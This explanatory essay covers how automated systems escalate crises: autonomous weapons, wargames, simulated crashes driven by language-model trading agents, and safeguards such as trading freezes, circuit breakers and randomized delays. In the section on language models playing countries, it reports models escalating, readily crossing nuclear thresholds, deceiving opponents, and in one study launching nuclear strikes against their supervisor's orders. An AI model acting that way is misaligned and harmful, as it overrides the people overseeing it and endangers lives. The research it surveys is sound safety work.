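An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone switches it on. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses common terms for how much control people keep. With a human in the loop, a person chooses the target and orders the attack. With a human on the loop, the machine does both while a person supervises and can intervene.

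In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compares the danger of an encounter between two countries' weapons to the stock market flash crash of 2010 and calls it a "flash war". Rival trading firms do not show each other their code, and rival armies have even better reasons not to, so neither army can test its weapons against the other's. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that nobody could ever test or truly foresee such an encounter. Trading could resume after the crash because an exchange had the power to stop everyone at once, but no such authority exists in a war.

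Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, reach a similar conclusion from Cold War history and experience with remotely controlled aircraft. They expect autonomous weapons to spread easily, set off an arms race and make crises less stable. If two swarms of armed drones patrolled close together, each would have seconds to react to signs of an attack, whereas Petrov had minutes to assess a false alarm caused by sunlight. A glint of sunlight could be enough to trigger an attack.

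In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, defence researcher Burgess Laird (2020) expects that a country facing autonomous weapons would fear a sudden, crippling attack and feel pressure to strike first, as in Schelling's argument. He also thinks machines may misread restraint. If one side fights less intensely for a day to leave room for talks, a program built to exploit every opening may attack harder, so a signal that normally calms a conflict would escalate it.

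The third mechanism is that an attack may threaten more than the attacker intends. Laird imagines NATO swarms destroying air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to drive back an invasion. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it and use nuclear weapons while it still could.

The loop is easiest to picture between computer networks, where attacks arrive almost instantly and cost little. Defense One describes two countries whose defences automatically trace an intrusion and attack the computers it came from. Country A breaks into B's network to steal information, B's defences attack A's computers, and A's defences attack back. The number of attacks may grow past a preset limit, at which point the programs attack other networks too. Either country could end the loop by stopping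 its own attacks, which one trading firm among a hundred could not do, but the country that stopped first would leave its networks open to the other's attacks.

The comparison with markets is weak in places. Everybody who trades a share responds to the same price within milliseconds, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and an army runs out of drones. Many existing automatic weapons are also unlikely to spread a cascade. When a ship's defensive gun shoots down an incoming missile, it does not damage the ship that launched the missile, so it triggers no response from the other side. Advocates of the comparison also sometimes simplify the 2010 flash crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes high-frequency trading programs as the main drivers of the crash, which is more than the official investigation or later research established. Its stronger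 argument is that frightened investors made the fall worse, so a commander who can intervene may also escalate. If the commander has only minutes to consider a machine's recommendation, requiring his approval may delay the next step without preventing it.

There is no public record of a flash war, in which the autonomous weapons of two sides set each other off and escalate before people can stop them. The nearest known cases are accidents with a single automated system. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, for example, the radar of an American Patriot air-defence battery locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy threat and fired a missile that hit it, so a person decided on the second of the two steps.

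### Red lines in software

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how a cascade of this kind could grow into a world war. It presents this as one of several ways AI might lead to the death of almost everyone, without claiming that it will happen.

In one scenario, countries guard their borders with millions of drones, which become so numerous and fast that AI systems have to control them. Governments write "red lines" into the software, and the drones attack at once if a rival crosses one. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening these rules. The early rules cover little, but the counterattacks they trigger are excessive. One counterattack therefore crosses a deeper red line on the other side and provokes a larger response. Reversing the process is technically difficult and makes leaders look weak to their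 own voters. The machines keep fighting even as the populations they were defending die out.

The escalation depends on each counterattack going further into the other side's territory than the intrusion that triggered it. If every counterattack goes 1.5 times as far as the intrusion before it, an intrusion of one kilometre leads to one of 58 kilometres after ten rounds. If every counterattack goes only 80% as far, the tenth goes about 100 metres. A government could choose the second rule without giving up automatic defence, but in the scenario it chooses the first because an excessive threat looks more impressive in negotiations. This motive is believable, and the resulting escalation resembles Richardson's equations with larger reaction terms. How long the fighting lasts is the least convincing part, because two fleets that fight at machine speed would also lose drones at machine speed,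 and leaders have usually become more willing to look weak as the destruction came closer to home.

### A wargame with thinking machines

Researchers have no real flash war to study, so they have asked people to play through invented ones. In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study that included a wargame set in a future East Asia. In the scenario, China dominated the region, the United States was working with Japan and South Korea to contain it, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons.

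The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the game move by move. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States and Japan held a large exercise near disputed islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully automatic, as a sign of resolve. China only watched at first, then followed the advice of an AI system and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not understand the purpose of this move, and the blockade failed.

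China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of the uncrewed ones. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with people on board. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

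Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". RAND also reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The sequence of moves only partly supports this. The players appear to have chosen both China's harder line after the blockade and the allies' sinking of the submarine. Automation most clearly contributed confusion over the single destroyer and a temptation to attack uncrewed targets. Wong recalls that it became a different game once people had died.

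RAND's researchers concluded from the game that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. The drawback of the allies' restraint was that it let China choose when to escalate.

RAND ran one game with one group of players and did not run the same crisis with ordinary weapons, so nobody can say how much of the escalation came from the machines, the scenario or the players. A bolder Japanese team, for example, might have sunk the destroyer on the first day. Laird co-wrote the study, so his warnings do not independently confirm its findings.

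### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg's wargames compare how players respond to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft, a comparison that RAND's wargame lacks. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Lin-Greenberg had noticed the contrast, but the two incidents could have differed in many other ways, so he designed a crisis in which only the aircraft changed.

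He recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams. Each team played American planners who had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

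None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. The drone teams chose measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Several of their players worried that Katunia would take advantage if they did nothing, but as one officer put it, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players who had lost a crew sounded angrier and were more willing to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, though even they picked targets that would limit casualties.

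If the type of aircraft had made no difference, all three teams that chose strikes would have been in the crewed group by chance about once in 35 times. This result is suggestive, but Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for statistical conclusions. Researchers can run far more games with language models as players. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews some in which the models escalated, but those games don't measure how military officers behave. Lin-Greenberg instead surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario, asking them to choose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

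The result is therefore fairly solid on the question he asked, how American officers react to a single loss. It doesn't show how a cascade would develop, because nobody played Katunia and so no team had to deal with a response to its own response. People also chose every response, after a discussion in which they could decide that a machine wasn't worth a war. An automatic rule that retaliates against any attack on an aircraft would treat crewed and uncrewed aircraft alike unless somebody had written in the distinction.

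More frequent losses could also outweigh restraint after each loss. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they did not expect retaliation. Suppose that 60% of attacks on crewed aircraft lead to a retaliatory strike but only 10% of attacks on drones do. If rivals shoot down ten drones for every crewed aircraft they would otherwise have attacked, the ten drone attacks lead to an average of one retaliatory strike, compared with 0.6 for the single attack on a crewed aircraft.

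## When the automated responders are AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, might treat the loss of a drone as less serious than the loss of a crew, even without specific instructions to do so. Its responses are not strictly predefined, but they still happen without a new human decision and can trigger other systems, as predefined responses can.

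Suppose a car alarm used a language model to judge from microphone audio whether someone was stealing the car. The model would usually recognize a neighbour's siren, so two such alarms would be less likely to keep setting each other off. But it might judge the same sound differently on different nights, because a language model's output is normally partly random. The alarm might also go off in response to something that could never trip an ordinary one, such as a quiet conversation about car theft. If every car in the street used the same model, a conversation that set off one alarm would probably set off most of them.

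Such agreement is dangerous even when the average response is mild. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of selling after some news. If they decide independently, about ten sell, and there is almost no chance that 30 do. If they always reach the same decision, the average is still ten, but one time in ten all 100 sell.

### Three models and one headline

Wang and Saxena measured how the language models gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini) trade. They described a stock and a 300-share position in it to each model and asked for one order to buy, sell or hold. The 108 descriptions combined three companies, nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, and a position that was either new or already down 3%. Half the descriptions included an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. Each model answered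 every description three times, for a total of 324 calls per model.

When the headline was present, Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case, even if the price had just risen by 6%. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

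Wang and Saxena also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release from 2000 that had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold in at least 90% of cases when shown either a false tweet sent from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 or a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, but Luna held in 318 of 324 cases, usually answering that the news needed confirmation.

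Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the 2013 tweet referred to "the President", but in only 28% when it named Barack Obama, as the original had. When Gemini didn't sell on the original wording, its reply usually mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax. It had apparently recalled the event instead of judging the claim. A developer who tested an agent only on famous hoaxes would therefore overestimate how well it resists new ones.

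### From one decision to a crash

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one stock with up to 800 agents, each holding 300 shares. Each agent acted every four minutes, at staggered times, and bought, sold or held with the probabilities measured in the first experiment. Other traders knew the stock was worth $100 and bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below that.

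These buyers determine how far a steady sale moves the price. Someone who sells 200 shares a second pushes the price down until the buyers take 200 a second, at about $2.50 below the true value. In the simulation, selling at this rate for ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6% without any agents. A faster sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes, meant to resemble the 2010 flash crash, lowered it by 9.2%.

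Without agents, the false headline barely moved the price. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs. With 200 agents the share rose to 92%, and with 300 or more every run crashed. Two hundred agents held 60,000 shares, half as many as in the ten-minute sale, but they sold within four minutes. The simulation also assumes that each sale moves the price up to five times as far when the market is volatile. When Wang and Saxena removed this assumption, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 always did.

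Most of the fall after the headline came from agents responding directly to it, not from a cascade. Luna's agents ignore prices, so none of them was responding to another's sale, yet 400 of them lowered the price by 9.6%, as much as 400 DeepSeek agents did. They all responded to the same headline, much as Chiodo and Müller's electricity companies all responded to the same low price at 2 a.m.

The 2010-sized crash, which had no headline, is a better test for a cascade. In that crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, because each sale pushed more agents into a loss and made them more likely to sell. With 800 DeepSeek agents, the fall reached 23.7%. With 400 Gemini agents, it reached only 10.8%, and Luna's agents made no difference.

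The probabilities come from only nine answers for each combination of price change, position and headline. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was usually between 15.8% and 18.1%, so that result is fairly stable. The chance that 300 of them would turn the ten-minute sale into a crash was much less certain, ranging from 40% to 100%. Wang and Saxena also ran a check in which Luna itself made every decision in the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that its earlier sales had moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the measured probabilities.

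### Stopping agents without asking the model

Wang and Saxena tested several controls that work without the model's cooperation. The table gives the average deepest fall, with 400 DeepSeek agents in every row except the first.

| Control | False headline | Ten-minute sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze on new orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
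| Halt after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze was the most useful control overall. If the price drops unusually far within one minute, it blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes, including orders from agents that have already decided to sell. It sometimes stops harmless trading. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

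Requiring a second source removes the effect of a false headline but does not stop agents from selling because the price is falling. This check can also fail if another outlet copies the false report. When the check did not cover a random quarter of 800 agents, the headline still crashed the market in at least 80% of runs.

The exchange used the same pause rule that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. In 300 runs with the headline, trading never paused, because the agents' sales arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

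A loss limit that halted an agent after a 3% loss worked fairly well. But a stop-loss order, which sells the agent's position at the same point, made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits.

The freeze may work better in this simulation than it would in a real market. During the 2010 crash, trading firms' own pauses did harm by removing buyers. In the simulation, the buyers who know the true value never pause, run out of money or doubt their information, and most of the agents that the freeze stops are sellers.

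### What a four-minute delay does

The four-minute interval comes from a test of TradingAgents, a widely used open-source design in which several AI agents in different roles discuss each trade. TradingAgents typically took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision, even in its fastest configuration.

This is far too slow for a model that has to decide when to cut losses. The steepest part of the E-mini's fall in the 2010 flash crash lasted little more than four minutes, so an agent that began thinking about whether to sell at its start would have decided close to the bottom.

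But the delay also slows the cascade. A group of 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the 2010-sized crash to 17.3% when they decided every four minutes, and to 35.9% when they decided every minute. An agent that decides every four minutes has only one or two chances to join a five-minute sale, whereas one that decides every minute has about five. Each investor might reasonably want a faster agent, but the crash would be much worse if all of them had one.

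Spreading out the decisions helped less as the number of agents grew. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Similarly, splitting each agent's sale into four smaller orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

### Learning from losses and reasoning about others

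Some AI trading programs use language models, while others learn by trial and error. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article published by the European Central Bank, compared the two kinds. The simulated investors owned shares in a fund and had to decide whether to redeem them, or take their money out early. Redeeming becomes more attractive as more investors do it.

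The trial-and-error investors used a method called Q-learning. In its simplest form, the program keeps an estimate *Q* of what each action pays. After receiving a payoff *r*, it changes the estimate to

*Q* + *a*(*r* − *Q*),

where *a* determines how much it learns from one experience. Suppose that staying in the fund pays $1.50 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing, while redeeming always pays $1. Staying is worth $1.35 on average. But if *a* is 0.3, a single bad result lowers a correct estimate of $1.35 to about $0.95, and the program starts to redeem. It will not discover its mistake unless it occasionally tries staying again.

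In the simulations, this effect led all the Q-learning investors to redeem even when the fund was strong. Language models never redeemed in that case because they reasoned about average payoffs instead of learning from individual losses. In the middle range, where staying is best if others stay and redeeming is best if others redeem, identical models with identical instructions made different guesses about one another, so some redeemed and others stayed.

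The language models agreed much more when each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. *Ex Machina*, the full paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, explains that this gave them a shared basis for guessing what the others would do, and they redeemed when the fund fell below roughly the cutoff that economic theory predicts. This makes their behaviour more predictable but not always safer, because investors who use the same cutoff also leave together when the fund falls below it.

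Other experiments found language models much more prone to runs. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors who could withdraw in any of 12 rounds. The bank paid them from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal could leave it weaker. It would have survived if everyone had stayed, but it failed in 77% of the 35 simulations across seven models. In a similar game about lenders who could renew a loan or demand repayment, 83% of simulations ended in failure.

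The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which the outcome depended on the depositors, which correspond to the middle range where Anand and colleagues also found partial redemptions. The depositors in Fu and colleagues' simulation could also watch the bank weaken from round to round and respond to one another's withdrawals. Part of the high failure rate may come from the simulation's method, which asked each agent for a probability of withdrawing and then drew the action at random. A depositor that reports 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, although it might never withdraw if it had to choose between withdrawing and staying.

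Bank failures fell to 26% of runs when depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. Across the three kinds of games that Fu and colleagues studied, paying participants to commit attracted about half as many early commitments as coalitions did. Early commitments mattered because they kept depositors from leaving before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

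### Different models making the same trade

Agents built on different models may still respond alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven language models in 64 trading scenarios and found that more capable models were more alike in the part of their trading that did not help correct a wrong price. Whether the same company had built the models made no clear difference, but seven models are too few to rule one out.

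If models' errors each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, averaging any number of models cannot reduce the error variance below ρσ². In this experiment, that shared variance was about half the variance of a single model's error.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, used this result to estimate how many independent investors a large population of AI-advised clients resembles. His formula is

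1 / ((1 − *h*)(ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*)),

where *h* is the share of the variation in advice that comes from each client's own circumstances, and *H* is the chance that two clients use the same AI provider. He took *H* from the market shares of AI chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of worldwide use. With *H* = 0.66, ρ = 0.48 and an assumed *h* of 0.4, the answer is about two. Even if no two clients shared a provider, it would be only about 3.5.

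In Kohli's simulation, this similarity did not cause market-wide selling. He modelled clients whose agents chose among 20 shares and also followed automatic risk rules. One rule reduced a client's holdings when prices became more volatile, and another halved them after a 15% loss. The agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, whereas the risk rules triggered sales across all the shares at once. When the agents managed 5% of the market, their trading lowered the whole market by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

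Kohli found that changing the rules reduced the worst falls much more than changing the models did. Splitting the clients equally among ten AI providers had no measurable effect. Spreading each trade over five days reduced the falls by 24%, and giving the agents different settings for their risk rules reduced them by 52%. A limit on the agents' total daily trading, which took effect only when they traded heavily, reduced the falls by 35%. Combining these last three changes reduced them by 63%, at no measurable cost to the clients. Varied settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, and slower trading worked best for rules that respond to losses.

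This result depends partly on how Kohli built his agents. They follow equations instead of calling a language model, and their opinions normally change a portfolio only slightly, whereas the three models in Wang and Saxena's test sold a whole position because of one headline. When Kohli gave the agents of the largest provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days, the market fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when he did the same to one of ten equal providers. Having several providers therefore helps against one provider's mistake, but not against risk rules that trigger selling all at once.

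Variety also gave limited protection in Wang and Saxena's experiment, where a market with a mix of the three models crashed as often after the headline as one with DeepSeek alone. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) argues that models built by different teams can still place the same trade, so a regulator should compare their trades as well as their designs. Variety can even add a danger. Luna's agents did not sell when prices fell until Wang and Saxena gave them five different investor personalities, one of them a trader who follows recent price movements. With 400 such agents, the ten-minute sale led to a crash in every run.

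### Language models in charge of countries

Unlike Lin-Greenberg's wargames, those with language models playing every country let each side answer the other's responses, and researchers can repeat them many times.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) carried out the best-known early study. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how a single model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at the start, and none calmed the situation over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, the only one that had not been trained with rewards for answers people preferred, escalated most. Fujimoto and Benz add that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare but appeared with most of the models.

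These models are all old, but newer ones have not clearly done better. Fujimoto and Benz also report a 2025 study of 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and o1, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models that reasoned at greater length before answering were no safer.

Elbaum and Panter replied that simple settings can prevent much of this behaviour. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each action from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation. With the usual settings, the average score was 6.37. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting reduced the score by 57%, and no nuclear actions occurred in those ten games. Asking it to weigh its goals against the risk of an unwanted response reduced the score by 28%.

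Lowering the temperature (*T*), a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, reduced the score by up to 48%. The setting raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model chooses between two one-word answers, "attack" with a probability of 10% and "wait" with 90%. Lowering *T* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of an attack to about 1.2%. But if the chance of an attack was already 60%, the same change raises it to about 69%. A low temperature therefore suppresses rare mistakes but makes a mistake more frequent if it was already the most likely answer. It also makes copies of the same model respond more alike.

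The study is encouraging, but it covers only one model, one peaceful starting situation and ten games for each setting. Even with the de-escalation prompt, the average score on the last day was 6.5, well above the average for the whole game, so escalation still grew over time. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand might have scored very well.

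In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the two sides of simulated nuclear crises for more than 300 turns in total. According to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the models reasoned about their opponents' thinking and tried to deceive them, and all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds. Payne concluded that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not restrain the models.

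Payne ran every game in English, so *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asks whether the cultural associations of another language could make models more restrained. The country a model plays can also matter. In a study by Jensen and colleagues, summarized by Elbaum and Panter, seven models answered questions about 400 international situations and were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. If the assigned country or the language of the instructions changes how a model responds, a model that behaved safely in one set of games could behave differently in a real crisis.

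### From simulations to agents in use

AI agents already trade for real customers. Wang and Saxena report that by September 2026 the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents can trade, and that the Bank of England publicly warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey in which 62% of 938 US investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Taking advice from an AI tool is not the same as letting it trade, though, and only 22% used the tools to help decide what to hold.

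The number of agents alone does not show how close markets are to the simulated crashes. Wang and Saxena simulated a market like that of a thinly traded stock, in which a $12 million sale over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, they needed about 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is only 1% of Robinhood's AI trading accounts, but they would all have to own the same stock, respond to the same news and sell everything within a few minutes.

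Many published trading designs are also not ready to trade. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven, and none could send an order to a broker. They produced recommendations or tested strategies on past prices. Someone who connected such a program to a real account could add loss limits or leave them out. The military uses that Elbaum and Panter describe are also mainly advisory, such as suggesting options to senior officials, so a person would still have to act on the model's answer.

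Real trading data would be better evidence, but Kohli notes that data on how AI agents trade do not yet exist at scale. Even good measurements may soon be out of date. Most of the designs Wang and Saxena reviewed used versions of GPT-4 in their published tests, while TradingAgents now uses GPT-6 Sol by default. When a provider updates a model, thousands of agents may start responding differently on the same day, even though their owners haven't changed any rules.

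## Ways to slow or stop a cascade

Some safeguards act on what an automated system does, regardless of how it reaches its decisions. For example, a limit on how many shares an AI agent may sell in a minute works the same way after the agent's model is updated. Such safeguards can reduce the size of each response, delay it, weaken the connections that carry it to other systems, or control whether the process continues. All of them have drawbacks during normal operation, and some can make a cascade worse.

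### Limiting the size of each response

A position limit caps how much one firm or program may hold, which also limits how much it can sell in a panic. A rate limit caps how much it may do in a given time.

Whoever limits how fast each trading program can sell has to know how many programs are running, and the owner of one program usually doesn't. Suppose buyers can take 3,000 shares a minute without much effect on the price, and ten programs hold 6,000 shares each. If they all sell everything within a minute, buyers face 60,000 shares. If each is limited to 200 shares a minute, they sell 2,000 a minute in total and finish in half an hour. But if there are 50 such programs, the same limit allows 10,000 a minute.

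An owner with a good reason to sell also has to wait that half hour, perhaps while the price falls. Position limits restrict how much market makers can buy from frightened sellers. A program that reaches its limit has to stop buying and may then start selling to make room. A limit also needs a program to enforce it, as Knight Capital's unenforced $2 million limit showed.

Computer services can limit retries in the same way. If clients may resend only one request for every ten new ones, a server that normally receives 700 requests a second never gets more than 770, however many fail. A server that can handle 1,000 a second can then recover from the kind of overload in which retries had doubled the load to 1,400. However, the limit also blocks useful retries when requests fail for reasons other than overload. If a faulty cable loses 30% of requests at random, two thirds of the failed requests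 get no second try, although most would have succeeded.

### Spreading out the thresholds

Designers can also make each response set off fewer others without making it smaller. Suppose 120 trading programs each sell once, when the price falls to the program's own threshold, and each sale lowers the price by one cent. If the thresholds are spread randomly over the dollar below the current price, there are an average of 1.2 for each cent, so the branching ratio is 1.2. A stray sale then has about a 31% chance of setting off nearly all the programs. If the thresholds are spread over $1.50 instead, the branching ratio falls to 0.8, and a stray sale leads to an average of about five sales, including itself.

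The calculation assumes that every sale lowers the price by the same amount, that nobody else trades, and that the owners don't change their thresholds. If some buyers withdraw and each sale lowers the price by 1.5 cents, the ratio returns to 1.2. The calculation also assumes that the thresholds are spread evenly across the range. People tend to choose round numbers, and if 30 of the 120 owners set thresholds within the same ten-cent span, the ratio there is 3.

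Programs at the bottom of the wider range sell up to 50 cents lower than they otherwise would have, so every owner would prefer to be near the top and get out before the others. Thresholds are therefore unlikely to stay spread out unless an exchange or regulator assigns them. On a power grid, the equipment also limits how far thresholds can be spread, since no operator can ask a solar plant to stay connected at a voltage that would destroy it. Varied settings look more promising where owners have little reason to prefer one over another. In Kohli's simulation of AI-advised investors, varying the settings of the risk rules cut the worst falls by about half.

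### Waiting before the next response

A client whose request fails can use exponential backoff, doubling its wait before each retry from one second to two, then four. If 1,000 clients lose their connection at the same instant and use the same waits, they all retry after one second, fail, and retry together two seconds later. Each client should therefore retry at a random moment within its waiting period. By the fourth retry, when the period is eight seconds, about 125 clients arrive each second instead of 1,000 at once.

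With longer waits between retries, some clients will wait eight seconds for a service that recovered after one. Longer waits also help less in a lasting overload than in a brief one. If clients resend every request once, the load still doubles, and waiting twenty seconds instead of two only delays the doubling by 18 seconds. That delay helps if the fault ends in the meantime, but otherwise someone also has to limit the number of retries.

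Random waits can help power grids too. Chiodo and Müller compare the danger of many devices switching on at 2 a.m. with "TV pickup", the jump in British electricity demand when a popular programme ends and viewers put the kettle on. Grid operators can prepare for TV pickup by reading the broadcast schedule, but they have no schedule of when electricity companies' programs will signal that power is cheap. Since 2022, British rules have required new home car chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before acting on such a signal. If 600,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each started at once, demand would jump by 4,200 MW. If their starts were spread over ten minutes, demand would rise by 420 MW a minute, which would give power stations time to respond.

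Delaying an automated response is riskier when the response protects equipment. Slower relays would probably have given operators in 2003 another quarter of an hour, but the lines would have stayed overloaded during that time. The line's owner bears the risk of damage, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else on the grid.

### Cutting the links between systems

Grid engineers can stop a cascade by disconnecting the lines between regions, so that each region is electrically separate. Relays did this at the French border during the Iberian blackout of April 2025, and the blackout barely affected the rest of Europe.

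An island has to balance its own generation and demand. If a region uses 10,000 MW and imports 1,500 of them, it must disconnect 15% of its demand within seconds of the separation, or its frequency collapses. A region that exports power has to reduce its generation just as quickly. Engineers therefore try to draw the boundaries where generation and demand roughly match, but a boundary that suits a winter evening may be wrong on a sunny afternoon. An island can also collapse with balanced power if its voltage is out of control, which is why disconnecting customers did not prevent the blackout in Spain.

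A computer service can divide its customers among ten separate copies of its software, so that an overload in one copy affects only a tenth of the customers. The service then needs more equipment, because a busy copy cannot borrow capacity from an idle one. Separation fails when the copies share a component. Amazon's zones were separate sites in 2011, but they shared one control plane, and the trouble spread through it.

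People can't break a link in a cascade unless they know it exists. Chiodo and Müller therefore propose public registers of automated systems, licences for those who develop or deploy them, and requirements to monitor them. A register could show that 50 programs are selling the same share when each owner knows only about their own. It would be less useful for programs whose behaviour changes after registration, and keeping it current would cost small firms the most.

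Who can apply such controls depends on who runs the systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, that an organisation governing every agent in a system can act on all of them. Organisations that deploy agents on a shared platform need common rules. On the open internet there is no central authority, and an organisation's controls do not apply to the outside agents that its own agents encounter.

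### Automatic halts on American exchanges

A stock exchange, unlike the open internet, has the authority to stop everyone at once. Since the 1987 crash, American exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a large fall. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% rule applies, according to the SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*.

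Market-wide trading halts are rare. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the exchanges used them on only one day between 1988 and the start of 2020, 27 October 1997. The rule then set limits in Dow points instead of percentages, and share prices had risen so much that the 350-point drop needed for the first halt was only about 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, but prices quickly fell to the next limit and trading ended early for the day. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the exchanges halted trading four times within ten days.

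Price bands for single shares are a response to the flash crash of 2010. Wang and Saxena simulated the bands for large companies' shares, which let the price move 5% either way from its recent average. For most smaller companies' shares, the limit is 10%. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

This rule paused trading about 43 times on an average day in 2025. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the exchanges that run the scheme, counts 97,195 occasions that year when a price reached the edge of its band, of which 10,763, or 11%, led to a pause. In the other cases, traders filled or withdrew the orders at the limit within 15 seconds. The committee sees no need to adjust the bands, and the exchanges told the SEC that the scheme has reduced the harm from sudden price moves. But the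 exchanges are judging their own rule, and it's impossible to tell from the number of pauses what prices would have done without them.

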